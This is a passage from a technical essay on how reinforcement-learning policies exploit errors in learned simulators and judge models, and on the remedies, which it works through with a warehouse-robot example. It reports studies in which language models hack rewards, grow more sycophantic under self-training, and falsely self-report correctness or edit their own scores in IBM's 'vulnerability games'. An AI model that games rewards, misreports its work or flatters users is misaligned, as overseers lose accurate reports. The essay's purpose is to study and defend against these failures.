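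Considering only sensible policies does not help. The set of policies whose value is within a fixed distance of the best contains an open subset, and so does the set of near-deterministic policies, which in every state choose one action with a probability of at least, say, 99%.

However, the theorem does not strictly cover most neural networks. A network with fewer parameters than the environment has states cannot vary every action probability independently, so the policies it can represent contain no open subset. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom policy had only 1,088 parameters. But the argument about small steps applies equally to a network's parameters. Unless the real and simulated gradients line up for every parameter setting, some small change to the parameters will raise one value and lower the other. The gradients seem unlikely to line up everywhere by accident if the simulator is imperfect.

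### Exploitation and reward hacking

The definition of exploitation follows the definition of hackability in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). That paper keeps the environment fixed and compares the true reward, which expresses what people want, with a proxy, which the agent trains on. The proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

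Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is safe. It sometimes fails to reward an improvement, but it never ranks a worse result above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

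Even the safe proxy becomes hackable once policies can act randomly. A robot that cleans the attic 99% of the time, and otherwise cleans nothing, scores 0.99 by both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen scores 0 by the proxy and 1 by the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the first robot far ahead, though its true reward is slightly lower. Skalse and colleagues proved that, on any set of policies with an open subset, every proxy is hackable unless it is trivial or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

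Their proof does not carry over to simulators, because a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards but depends on the simulator's predictions in a more complicated way. The gradient argument covers both cases. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also show that every case of exploitation can be recast as one of reward hacking. In the warehouse example, we can count how often each route puts the robot in each situation in the real warehouse. We can then define a new reward that is positive for situations the short route produces more often, such as being next to the worker, and negative for the others. Under this reward, the short route scores higher in the real warehouse, with no simulator involved.

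This link is mathematical, and the two problems still differ in practice. The developer never wrote the invented reward, and correcting it would not fix the simulator.

The reverse does not hold. Suppose the robot receives true reward for each step at which it flashes its warning light, and proxy reward for sounding its horn. The proxy is hackable, but the score depends only on the robot's own action, so no error in predicting what happens next could change the ranking of any two policies.

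Proxy rewards and simulators also differ when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward and any finite set of policies, there is an imperfect proxy that is not trivial and cannot be hacked, as in the cleaning example. (Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the proof needs one more condition, which excludes only a degenerate case.) Simulators have no such guarantee. The counterexample is a task with three policies where, whatever the simulator predicts, one policy earns the full reward at every step, one earns nothing and one falls in between. Every simulator ranks these three correctly, so none can produce a ranking that is imperfect but safe.

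Nothing in that counterexample can be exploited, so it refutes the general guarantee without showing that finite sets are dangerous. There is still no known condition that a developer choosing among ten saved policies could check to rule out exploitation, and whether a usable one exists is an open question. The guarantee for rewards also establishes only that some safe proxy exists, which may not be the one the developer is using.

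### The safe horizon

An inversion matters little if the two policies are almost equally good. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore call a simulator ε-exploitable only if one policy is better by more than a tolerance ε in reality and the other is better by more than ε in the simulator.

Such a disagreement requires large errors. Adding the two differences shows that the simulator must misjudge the two policies by more than 2ε in total, and so at least one of them by more than ε. If Lobel and Parr's bound is no larger than ε, this cannot happen. Setting the bound equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon:

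H(ε,δ) = [(1+ε) + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

A simulator with a worst error of δ is not ε-exploitable if the effective horizon is at most H. With ε = 1, the most that an agent can earn in one step, the formula for H simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. An error of 0.01 then allows an effective horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. For a robot that acts ten times a second, these horizons last about one second and ten seconds. To cover the warehouse robot's horizon of 333 steps, the guarantee would require an error of about 0.000009.

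A rougher rule that is easier to remember is that the horizon is safe if it is below √(ε/δ). For the same two errors, this gives 10 and 100 steps. Planning ten times as far with the same tolerance requires the simulator's error to be a hundred times smaller. If the tolerance instead grows with the task, so that the developer accepts disagreements of up to a tenth of the highest possible value, the error only has to be about ten times smaller. With that tolerance, the full formula allows the warehouse robot an error of about 0.0003.

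Under the definition of ε-exploitation, the size of an inversion is the smaller of the gain in simulated return and the loss in real return. Ariq and Ahmad gave one of their cheetah policies 500 more updates inside a frozen simulator. Its simulated return rose from 371.6 to 372.9, while its real return fell from 328.8 to 150.0. By the definition, this is an inversion of only 1.3, although the policy lost more than half its real return. The safe horizon still protects against such losses, because it keeps the simulation bound itself below ε. Within that horizon, a policy that scores higher in the simulator can be worse in reality by at most 2ε.

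A developer can also stay within the safe horizon by using shorter rollouts or a lower γ, but the robot still has to plan far enough ahead to reach its shelf.

### Applying the theorems to real simulators

The δ in these formulas is the worst error over all states and actions. In the warehouse, the simulator shows the worker stepping back after three steps when she actually stays where she is. In that one situation it gives all the probability to the wrong outcome, so δ is 1 however well it predicts everything else, and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε, or two steps with ε = 1.

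We can therefore infer little about δ from average accuracy. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. They propose training simulators against policies that search for such failures.

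Measuring δ directly takes many real samples, even in tiny environments. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives a number of real samples that is enough to certify a simulator's worst error. Some of its experiments use worlds with 16 states and four actions, or 64 state-action combinations. By its formula, certifying every prediction to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 98,000 samples of each combination, or more than six million in all. Certifying to within 0.0001 takes ten thousand times as many. In a warehouse, some combinations would also be too dangerous to sample deliberately, such as driving straight at a worker.

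Even if δ were known, it would be a poor measure of how exploitable a particular simulator is. Zhu and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small error can reverse the order of two nearly equal actions, while the largest possible error can leave the value of every policy exactly right. A simulator that gets the colour of every box wrong does no harm if colour affects neither the reward nor anything that happens later. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared the guaranteed limits with the actual exploitation in an environment with three states, a γ of 0.9 and policies that vary in a single number. The highest possible value in this environment is 10.

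| Worst error δ | Largest actual exploitation | Limit from the safe horizon theorem | Limit from the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 | 14 |
| 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 | 64 |
| 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 | 81 |

The simulator with the largest error was much less exploitable than the one with an error of 0.64. The square-root rule is useless here because all its limits exceed the highest possible value. The theorem's limits are valid but far above what happened, because they must also cover the worst possible simulator with the same δ.

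The inevitability theorem has the opposite weakness. It guarantees that an inversion exists, but not that it is large or that training will find it. The proof constructs its pairs by taking tiny steps, so many pairs barely differ. When Ariq and Ahmad continued training ten policies per task in the frozen simulators, 30% of the cheetah cases and 20% of the walking cases ended in inversions. On average, the simulated return also fell, but by less than the real return. Most of the damage came from declines that the simulator underestimated.

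The theorems also assume a finite number of states, while positions and camera images vary continuously. If the simulator places a worker one millimetre from her true position, its prediction and the real outcome do not overlap, so δ is 1 even though the error is trivial. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an alternative measure, the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the outcomes are.

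*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves a simulation lemma for continuous states that also measures errors as distances. The lemma requires γL to be less than 1, where L is the most by which one step can multiply an existing error, including the policy's reaction to it. At a γ of 0.997, L must be below about 1.003, so the lemma does not cover the warehouse simulator with an L of 1.02. The bound held in all 525 test cases that met the conditions, but in the median case it was about 65 times the actual gap.

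All the results about exploitation assume that the reward is correct. If the deduction for driving near the worker is too small, the short route scores higher both in reality and in a perfect simulator. A perfect simulator has zero error, so the safe horizon is unlimited, but the robot still drives past the worker. The theorem about reward hacking does bear on this problem. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task, treated as a proxy for people's broader values, will invariably be hackable. They also call their definition arguably too strict, since a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. They recommend validating any policy trained on a learned reward before deploying it.

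## What repeated training corrects and what it entrenches

Closed-loop training gives a developer repeated chances to catch an error, because each round can add new recordings from the real environment. But those recordings cover only what the current policy does. The next round therefore tends to correct an error that leads the policy into situations that would expose it, while an error that keeps the policy away from such situations can last indefinitely.

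### Two routes and three errors

Suppose the warehouse robot can choose only between the long route and the short route past the worker. Each route has a score from 0 to 1 for how well it meets the human criteria. In every round, the robot drives the route that scored higher in training through the real warehouse. The developer then refits the simulator to recordings of those drives. The scores could start out wrong in three ways.

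| Error | Long route: training score | Long route: true score | Short route: training score | Short route: true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator overrates the short route | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Simulator underrates the long route | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Judge model overrates the short route | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

When the simulator overrates the short route, the robot drives it, the worker stays where she is, and the recorded score is only 0.5. Suppose each refit closes half the gap between the simulated score and the recorded one. After one refit, the short route's simulated score drops from 0.9 to 0.7, below the long route's 0.8, and the robot switches to the long route.

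This correction requires the robot to drive past a real worker. If each refit closed only a tenth of the gap, the robot would need three rounds of these drives before it switched to the long route. After switching, it collects no more data on the short route, so the correction stops with that route's simulated score at 0.7, although the true score is 0.5. That does no harm while the long route is open. But if building work closes the long route and the only alternative is a new route worth 0.6, the robot goes back to driving past the worker until further refits lower the short route's simulated score again.

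Now suppose the simulator underrates the long route, perhaps because pallets often blocked that aisle in the weeks when the developer made the first recordings. The robot takes the short route, the recordings confirm its score of 0.5, and the refit changes nothing. The tenth round is the same as the first. The robot gives up 0.3 on every delivery, and the developer sees no sign of it, since the simulator correctly predicts everything the robot does. A few drives along the long route would be enough to fix this, because one refit would raise its score to 0.6. (Real simulators are less tidy. One network predicts both routes, so recordings of one can change the predictions for the other, for better or worse.)

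In the last row, the simulator is exact, but the judge model fails to detect the worker half hidden by a shelf. Real drives go as the simulator predicted, and the same judge model scores them 0.9 again, so more real data only makes the developer more confident. The error lasts until someone asks a person to score the drive, and that person would give it 0.2. The error is then easy to find, because the robot repeats it on every delivery and almost any clip will show it. An underrated long route is harder to discover, because no clip of the short route could show that the long one would have been better.

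In the robot arm experiments, the researchers fine-tuned the judge model on human marks only in the first round. A later policy could exploit mistakes in the judge that the first policy's attempts never exposed.

### Loops without new real data

If the robot never drives in the real warehouse between rounds, even the short route's inflated score of 0.9 goes uncorrected, and each round makes the policy more likely to take that route. Refitting the simulator to its own rollouts doesn't help, because the route also scores 0.9 in those rollouts.

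Some language-agent systems, such as Simia, work under this condition. Simia's developers generated more than 90,000 artificial transitions, according to the survey by Li and colleagues. In SPA, another system in the survey, the agent also generates its own episodes, but in the real environment. Correction is possible in SPA because it replaces any state the model made up with the one that actually occurred.

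### Losing the evidence

So far the robot has always taken the route with the higher score. Most policies in training choose partly at random, which gives the developer some chance of discovering that a behaviour is underrated, but training tends to remove this randomness. Suppose the robot starts by taking the underrated long route half the time, and each round of simulated practice halves that share. If it makes 50 real deliveries per round, 25 go by the long route at first, then about 12, 6 and 3, and by the sixth round fewer than one on average. A developer who refits the simulator after the first 25 will correct the error easily, but one who runs six rounds of simulated practice before collecting any real data will probably never see the error.

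A reward model can lose its evidence too, if developers retrain it on the agent's output using the model's own labels. Suppose people have labelled 1,000 clips of the robot, and the reward model labels 5,000 new clips every night. After a week, human labels make up less than 3% of its training data. The reward model failed to detect the half-hidden worker, so it labelled all the clips of her "safe", and it now trains on those labels.

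Selection by score can spread a fault quickly. Suppose 30% of an assistant's answers flatter the user, and the judge model always scores flattering answers above the rest. If the assistant writes three answers to each question and trains to imitate the highest-scoring one, 66% of the answers it imitates are flattering. A second round run the same way raises the share to 96%. If flattery had no effect on the judge model's scores, the share would stay at 30%.

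The tasks themselves can also adapt to the agent. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, trained two language models together: an agent that attempts tasks and a generator that writes them. The generator's reward depends only on p, the agent's success rate on a batch of tasks:

R = exp(−β(p − 0.5)²)

The constant β sets how quickly the reward falls as the success rate p moves away from one half. One half is a good target because, when each attempt either succeeds or fails, the strength of the learning signal is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest there. At a success rate of 95%, the signal is about a fifth as strong as at one half. The method achieved gains of up to 40.3% over other agents of the same size on five benchmarks, and it did better than training on a fixed set of Gemini-written tasks 3.3 times as large.

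The generator's reward doesn't measure whether the tasks resemble real ones or whether people would approve of a success. Suppose such a generator wrote deliveries for the warehouse robot, and the judge model could not see the half-hidden worker. The judge would count every delivery past her as a success. The generator would earn little reward for such deliveries and gradually stop writing them, so they would disappear from training before anyone had examined them. Deliveries that can only succeed by an untried long route would also disappear, because the robot would always fail them. GenEnv excludes any batch with a success rate below 40% or above 60% from the generator's training.

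In GenEnv, the agent's own attempts go back into its training pool if they are valid, meaning that the commands run and a checker can score the result. The agent may still have behaved badly in a valid attempt. SIMA 2, a game-playing agent, also learns from its own earlier experience. GenEnv does limit how far the task generator can move from its starting point, which slows any narrowing of the tasks.

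### When an algorithm changes its own data

In all these examples, the system's behaviour changes the data it will learn from next. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call this auto-induced distributional shift in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They stress that it is not bad in itself. A system that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing crashes, which is its purpose. But a news recommender that aims to predict clicks can improve its accuracy either by learning what its readers like or by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

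Training does not always favour the second method, even when it would raise the score. Krueger and colleagues built a simple test of when it does. A learner has to predict two random numbers that average zero, so the best honest prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes constant from the next step on and therefore easy to predict. An ordinary learner passes the test by predicting zeros, because it is trained to reduce only the error at the current step.

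Adding population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, changed the result. Because this method compares learners after many steps, it favours those that made their own data easier, and many then failed the test. In a simulated news service, recommenders trained this way also caused earlier, faster and larger shifts in users' interests. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefits from the changes it caused, solved the problem in the simple tests but not in the news service.

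Developers of learned simulators could add such a comparison without meaning to, for example by running ten copies of the whole loop and keeping the one with the highest score. That copy might have the best policy, or its policy might have happened to avoid the situations its simulator predicts badly, so that refitting never lowered its score.

### Settling in the wrong place

A training loop with errors in it need not show visible trouble, such as scores that jump around. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) shows why by studying models whose predictions influence what happens. For example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank keeps retraining its model on the results, retraining may eventually return the same model. The paper calls such a model performatively stable,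 meaning that it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces.

A stable model is not necessarily the best one available. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. In one version of their example, the model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. Starting from θ = 0, retraining gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching 0.25. At that value the predicted and true probabilities are both 75%, so retraining no longer changes the model. Yet the average squared error is lower at θ = 0.33, where the predicted probability is 83% and the true probability is 77%. The overestimate makes heads more likely, and a more biased coin is easier to predict. This optimum minimizes only prediction error, regardless of whether people want the coin to be biased.

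Retraining provably converges to a stable point if the training loss is smooth and strongly convex (meaning that the loss rises noticeably with any move away from the best fit) and if small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. Under similar conditions, every stable point is close to the optimum.

The warehouse with the underrated long route meets neither requirement. A tiny change in the scores can switch the robot from one route to the other, and all the new data then comes from the other route. Because there are no recordings of the long route, the simulator fits its data equally well whether it scores that route 0.3, 0.4 or 0.49. All three scores are stable, and all leave the robot with 0.5 when it could have 0.8. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable solutions can be far from optimal.

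*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that repeated retraining can reach stable points with neural networks too. It also lists ways to help the process settle, such as slowing the retraining to prevent large jumps between rounds. A developer who sees the scores level off still can't tell whether the robot has found the best route or has stopped trying the others.

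### Measurements of entrenchment

Direct measurements are scarce, and the two most relevant studies, both from 2026, used language models without a learned simulator. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested how training on its own labels affects a model with a known fault. They fine-tuned open models to misbehave in specific ways, producing 108 faulty models. Some were sycophantic and confirmed a user's wrong answer to a sum, while others were reward hackers that cheated on tests of their work. Each model then generated new training labels, for instance by choosing the answer it was most confident in, revising its own draft or grading itself from 0 to 5, and trained on them once.

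Sycophancy fell in only 25% of 174 runs, while reward hacking fell in 63% of 175. Africa and Mani suggest that self-training preserves behaviour that stays the same from one attempt to the next. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, whereas the reward hacking took many forms.

Training a model on its own output did not by itself make it more sycophantic. When models wrote one answer per question and trained on it without scoring or revision, sycophancy fell by 0.7 percentage points. It rose by 4.2 points when they trained on the answers they were most confident in, and by 7.8 points when they trained on revised drafts. Using a separate reward model to choose the answers also increased sycophancy.

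The flattery calculation above is too simple to explain these results, because the scores had little connection with misbehaviour in most of the tests. The effect also depended heavily on the starting model. Among the Llama models, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base versions but hardly changed in those already trained to follow instructions. Since each model went through only one pass, the experiment doesn't show whether the effect grows over many rounds.

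IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a study that followed exploits as they developed. Pin-Yu Chen's team built four "vulnerability games", each with a loophole, and trained language models in them by reinforcement learning. In one game, a model answered questions and reported whether its answers were correct, with only occasional audits. In another, it could edit its own score in the file it submitted. The team designed these loopholes deliberately, so they were not mistakes by a learned simulator.

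In the self-grading game, the models first reported dishonestly by chance, earned a reward for it and then did it more and more. The team also tracked how many training steps it took for a new exploit to become a model's usual approach. That change can look sudden. Suppose an exploit starts out in one attempt in a thousand and each round of training doubles its odds. After five rounds it still appears in only 3% of attempts, and someone who checks 20 attempts will more likely than not miss it. After ten rounds it appears in half, and after seventeen in 99%.

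IBM Research also reports that exploits carried over to new tasks and helped models find other exploits faster. When the team fine-tuned a second model on the output of one that cheated well, the second model cheated more. Fixing the original loophole may therefore come too late, because later models may already have learned to cheat from the first one. The cheating often appeared alongside real improvements at the task, which makes it harder to notice.

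### Fitting the simulator to the policy's own data

An early remedy is to draw a fixed share of the simulator's training data from the current policy's own experience. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a simulator fitted only once has a weak guarantee, because no one can know in advance how far the policy will stray from the data and the guarantee has to allow for the worst case.

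Their method, an extension of an algorithm called DAgger, repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy in the current simulator.
2. Collect real data, half from running that policy and half from a fixed source of exploration, such as an expert operator.
3. Add the new data to everything collected so far and refit the simulator.
4. Return to the first step.

Because the policy's own experience makes up half of the new data, the simulator cannot fit its data well while being badly wrong about what the policy does. Ross and Bagnell prove that, after enough rounds, the best policy in the series falls short of any chosen comparison policy by at most

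planning error + c · H · ε

The planning error is how far training falls short of the best policy in the simulator. H grows with the square of the effective horizon, as in the simulation lemma. The term ε is the lowest average error that any simulator of the chosen type could reach on the combined data. The proof holds even if a perfect simulator is impossible, which matters for neural networks. If the method fails to find a good policy, no simulator of that type fits the data well, and the developer needs a better type.

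The factor c measures how well the exploration data cover the comparison policy. If that policy always takes the long route but only one in twenty exploration drives does, c is about 20. If none does, c is infinite and the guarantee is meaningless. The method therefore reliably corrects an overrated short route, because the robot drives it, but finds an underrated long route only if someone keeps driving that route for the exploration data. The method does not address the judge model's error, because the proof assumes the costs of all actions are known.

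Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter that had to hover and to circle with its nose pointing inwards. The method did better than fitting the simulator once, whichever source of exploration data they used, and at hovering it eventually did better than the expert controller. They also tested an older method that used the expert only in the first round. It improved at first and then plateaued, which they attribute to the lack of further expert data. After 50 equal rounds, only 2% of such a dataset comes from the expert, so a simulator can fit that part badly with little increase in its overall error.

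Newer systems use parts of this method. The robot arm experiments mixed older robot data into each refit, and WoVR also refits its simulator as the policy changes.

### Searching for the simulator's worst errors

Dann and colleagues don't wait for the policy to run into an error. They train a second policy to look for errors, and they choose the simulator by this objective:

min over simulators M̂ of max over policies π of |V(π, M) − V(π, M̂)|

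Here V(π, M) is the value of a policy in the real environment and V(π, M̂) is its value in the simulator. The inner part finds the policy with the largest gap between these values, and the outer part selects the simulator that makes this largest gap smallest. Because the objective uses the absolute difference, overrating and underrating count equally. In the warehouse, an overrated short route and an underrated long route both produce a gap of 0.4. A policy trained to get a high score would drive only the overrated route, whereas this search ranks the two routes equally.

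Comparing the real and simulated values of every possible policy would take far too many real drives. Dann and colleagues therefore turn the search into a reinforcement-learning problem of its own. The search policy acts in the real environment, and its reward at each step is the size of the simulator's error in predicting what happens next, measured by the Wasserstein distance. Ordinary training methods can then find a policy that runs into as much error as possible. If W is the total discounted error that the best such policy collects, then

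largest gap in value ≤ γ · L · W

where L is the most that a state's simulated value can change per unit of distance between states. The paper calls this a duality, but the theorem gives only an upper bound, since some errors, such as the wrong colour for a box, don't affect the value of any route.

Another network, the critic, estimates the simulator's errors by learning to distinguish recorded outcomes from predicted ones. The search policy collects new data where the critic's estimates are highest, the simulator trains on these data, and the cycle repeats. The search policy also receives some reward for doing the actual task. Otherwise it might collect data on complicated events that don't matter, such as how a robot's limbs move after it has fallen over.

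One experiment used five control tasks, including a swinging pendulum and a running cheetah. The initial data contained few examples of difficult situations, such as feet striking the ground or joints reaching their limits. In those situations, a standard simulator's prediction errors were 1.55 to 2.20 times as large as the new method's. The largest improvement was on the pendulum task, where the error in difficult situations fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but the average error over all situations rose from 0.055 to 0.076.

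These figures overstate the objective's own effect, because the standard simulator trained only on the initial data, while the other also trained on new data from the search. A second, fairer experiment gave both methods a million steps in the environment, with the standard method collecting its data using a policy that pursued the task reward. New policies trained entirely inside the finished search-based simulator came close to the best possible performance on all four tasks, while those trained inside the standard one failed on three. Both final simulators learned by a standard prediction loss, so the advantage came mainly from where the data had been collected. This is good evidence that collecting data only where reward is predicted leaves out data the simulator needs.

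The search can correct an underrated long route as well as an overrated short one. When the critic overestimates the error somewhere, the search policy goes there and the new data correct the critic. But the search policy is unlikely to try a route that no one has driven if the critic underestimates the error there, so that mistake can persist. The guarantee for a limited number of rounds therefore assumes that the collected data already cover all the relevant policies.

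The method also requires letting the agent experiment in the real environment, which in these tests was a conventional physics simulator. For a robot that acts ten times a second, a million steps would take about 28 hours of driving, much of it in the situations that its learned simulator predicts worst, such as close encounters with workers.

Real driving is not enough to correct the judge model's error. Dann and colleagues extend their objective to learned rewards, but they note that the difference between a reward model's score and what people want is unknown without human feedback. Their proposed loop trains a policy on the current reward model, shows people how the policy behaves and adds their corrections to the reward model's data. The first round would expose the drive past the half-hidden worker, because people would see the robot do it. The loop would help less with a good route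 that the reward model scores too low, because the robot would never drive it for anyone to see.

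## Limiting how much the policy learns from unreliable simulation

Refitting a simulator improves it only where new real data arrive, so some errors remain after every round. Developers can also limit the harm from these errors by changing how the policy trains. The policy can train in short stretches that start from recorded states, receive less reward where the simulator seems unreliable, or be penalized for departing from an earlier policy. All of these restrictions also keep the policy from learning some things that the simulator gets right.

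### Short rollouts from real states

Errors grow along a rollout, so one precaution is to keep rollouts short. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which starts each simulated rollout from a state recorded in the real environment and runs it for only k steps. This replaces a few long rollouts with many short ones that start from points throughout the recorded attempts. The warehouse robot would practise passing the worker from a recorded moment just before it reaches her, so the simulator would not have to generate the journey up to that point.

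Short rollouts have a drawback too. The starting states are real, but an earlier policy reached them, and the current policy might end up somewhere else. Janner and colleagues' bound on how far the simulated return can exceed the real one includes both effects. With its terms collected, it is

2r_max(γᵏ·ε_π·h² + k·ε_m·h)

Here r_max is the highest reward per step and h is the effective horizon. The policy's change, ε_π, is the largest difference in any state between its action probabilities and the earlier policy's, and ε_m is the simulator's error per step. Adding a step to the rollout shrinks the first term and enlarges the second, which lowers the bound as long as γᵏε_π is larger than ε_m.

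Suppose γ is 0.997 and the policy has changed by 0.1. The best rollout length is about 35 steps (3.5 seconds for the warehouse robot) if the simulator's error is 0.09, and about 230 steps if the error is 0.05. If the error is above 0.1, the developer should not use the simulator. In all these cases the bound guarantees nothing, because it is many times the highest possible return. Like the safe horizon, though, it shows how rollout length should depend on the simulator's accuracy.

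Janner and colleagues first assumed the worst about how accurate the simulator would be once the policy changed, and on that assumption the best length for simulated rollouts was always zero. They then measured the simulator's error while a policy trained. The error rose as the policy moved away from the data, but it rose more slowly when the simulator had more training data, which justified using the simulator.

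Very short rollouts can make a policy short-sighted. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that, in the extreme case, the policy pursues only immediate reward. A robot that practises for 3.5 seconds at a time would rarely see a box reach its shelf. Developers therefore usually train another network to estimate the return after the rollout stops. This network's errors then affect the policy, as do the simulator's.

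A fixed rollout length also applies in every situation, even though a simulator may be reliable in an empty aisle and unreliable beside a person. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts MBPO's rollouts to an estimate of where the simulator is reliable. The newer systems below extend this idea.

### A penalty for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, left the policy free to go anywhere in the simulator but reduced its reward where predictions are uncertain:

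r̃ = r − λu

The uncertainty u depends on the state and action, and the constant λ sets the size of the penalty. One way to measure u is to train several simulators on the same data from different random starting points and see how much their predictions differ.

Suppose three warehouse simulators place the worker 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 metres from the robot during the ten steps in which it passes her. The average is 1.6 metres. Judged by that average, the robot keeps its distance, so it loses nothing and the short route scores 0.548, ahead of the long route's 0.458. But one prediction is 0.4 metres from the average, so u is 0.4 at each of these steps. If λ is 0.05, the penalty is 0.02 per step and the short route's score falls to 0.402, so the robot takes the long route. If λ is 0.02, the score falls only to 0.490 and the robot still drives past the worker. (The simulators agree everywhere else.)

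Yu and colleagues proved that the method is safe if u is never smaller than the simulator's true error and λ is large enough. The penalized return then never exceeds the real one, and the trained policy π̂ satisfies

V(π̂) ≥ V(π) − 2λU(π)

for every other policy π, where V is the real value and U is the total discounted uncertainty that π runs into in the simulator. A policy that stays close to the recordings meets little uncertainty, so the trained policy should be at least nearly as good as the one that made them.

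The proof requires a very large λ. In the warehouse, with rewards of at most 1 per step, λ would be about 332. If a simulator misplaced 1% of the probability, the robot's penalty would be 3.3 per step, while a delivery earns only 1. Developers therefore choose λ by hand. Practical measures of u don't come with a guarantee either. In the main version of MOPO, each simulator outputs an estimate of the uncertainty in its own prediction, and u is the largest of these estimates. This measure also penalizes events that really are random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that disagreement between simulators is meant to capture only the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data.

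Even so, the penalty helped a great deal in tasks that took the policy away from its data. In one, a simulated cheetah had to learn to jump using recordings of running. Its average return was 4,017 with the penalty and −981 without it. In another, a simulated ant had to run at a 30-degree angle using recordings of running straight ahead. Its return was 2,531 with the penalty and 19 without it. Disagreement gave somewhat lower returns than the self-reported measure, at 3,577 for the cheetah and 2,256 for the ant. Neither measure makes up for missing data, and MOPO failed when the ant had to run at 60 or 90 degrees.

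The penalty can also keep a policy from learning skills shown in its data. One dataset for a hopping robot included a million steps by an expert. On a scale where the expert scores about 100, plain imitation of the data scored 111.9, while MOPO scored 23.7 and the same kind of training without a penalty scored 56.0. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to match the expert-level performance in its data.

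Researchers have nevertheless continued to use MOPO's penalty. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines it with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm to train policies for real robots from a fixed set of recordings.

### Ending the rollout in unknown territory

*MOReL* (2020) instead classifies every combination of state and action as either known or unknown. If the policy reaches an unknown combination, the rollout moves to a state called HALT, which it can never leave, and the policy receives a large negative reward, −κ. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual test, which classifies a combination as unknown if the simulators' predictions for it differ by more than a threshold.

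In the warehouse example, the highest and lowest predictions of the worker's distance differ by 0.8 metres. A threshold of 0.5 metres ends the rollout as soon as the robot comes near her, while a threshold of 1 metre has no effect. Yu and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. MOReL doesn't allow this, even where a short uncertain stretch leads to a much better route.

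### Staying near a reference policy

Developers can also avoid estimating the simulator's errors and simply keep the policy close to one they already trust, usually a policy trained to imitate people. They subtract a penalty from the return:

return − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from those of the reference policy, π_ref. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and becomes very large if the policy often takes actions that the reference policy almost never takes.

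We can treat the choice of route as a single decision and assume that the reference policy takes the short route once in 100 deliveries. A faulty simulator scores that route 0.504 and the long one 0.458. Without a penalty, training would make the robot always take the short route. With one, the best policy's odds of taking the short route are the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp(0.046/β). If β is 0.1, the robot takes the short route in only 1.6% of deliveries, but if β is 0.01, it does so in half of them. For a given β, the penalty is therefore much less effective against a large simulated advantage than a small one, and a policy that exploits a simulator often finds large ones.

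Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent, uses this penalty. Hafner and colleagues first trained a policy to imitate recorded human play. They then froze one copy as the reference policy and improved another by reinforcement learning in the simulator, with β set to 0.3. The algorithm also uses only whether an action's simulated return was better or worse than expected, not by how much. A greatly inflated prediction therefore shifts the policy no more than a slightly inflated one, although the shift is still in the wrong direction.

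Other parts of the design limit the effect of simulator errors. Every rollout starts from a recorded moment of play, and a separate network estimates the return after the rollout ends. To teach the policy useful skills, Hafner and colleagues drew half of the training sequences from moments where a player completed one of the tasks. They trained the simulator's predictions only on the other half, a uniform sample of play, so that it wouldn't learn to predict success too often.

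In 1,000 one-hour games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and obtained a diamond 0.7% of the time. An imitation agent built on the vision-language model Gemma 3 made the pickaxe 11% of the time. Practice in the simulator also made the policy faster than it was after imitation training alone, and helped most with the hardest items. So even with the penalty, the policy improved considerably on agents that only imitate the recordings. But most games still ended without a pickaxe, and a failed attempt in a video game does the player little harm.

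### WoVR: practising near the point of failure

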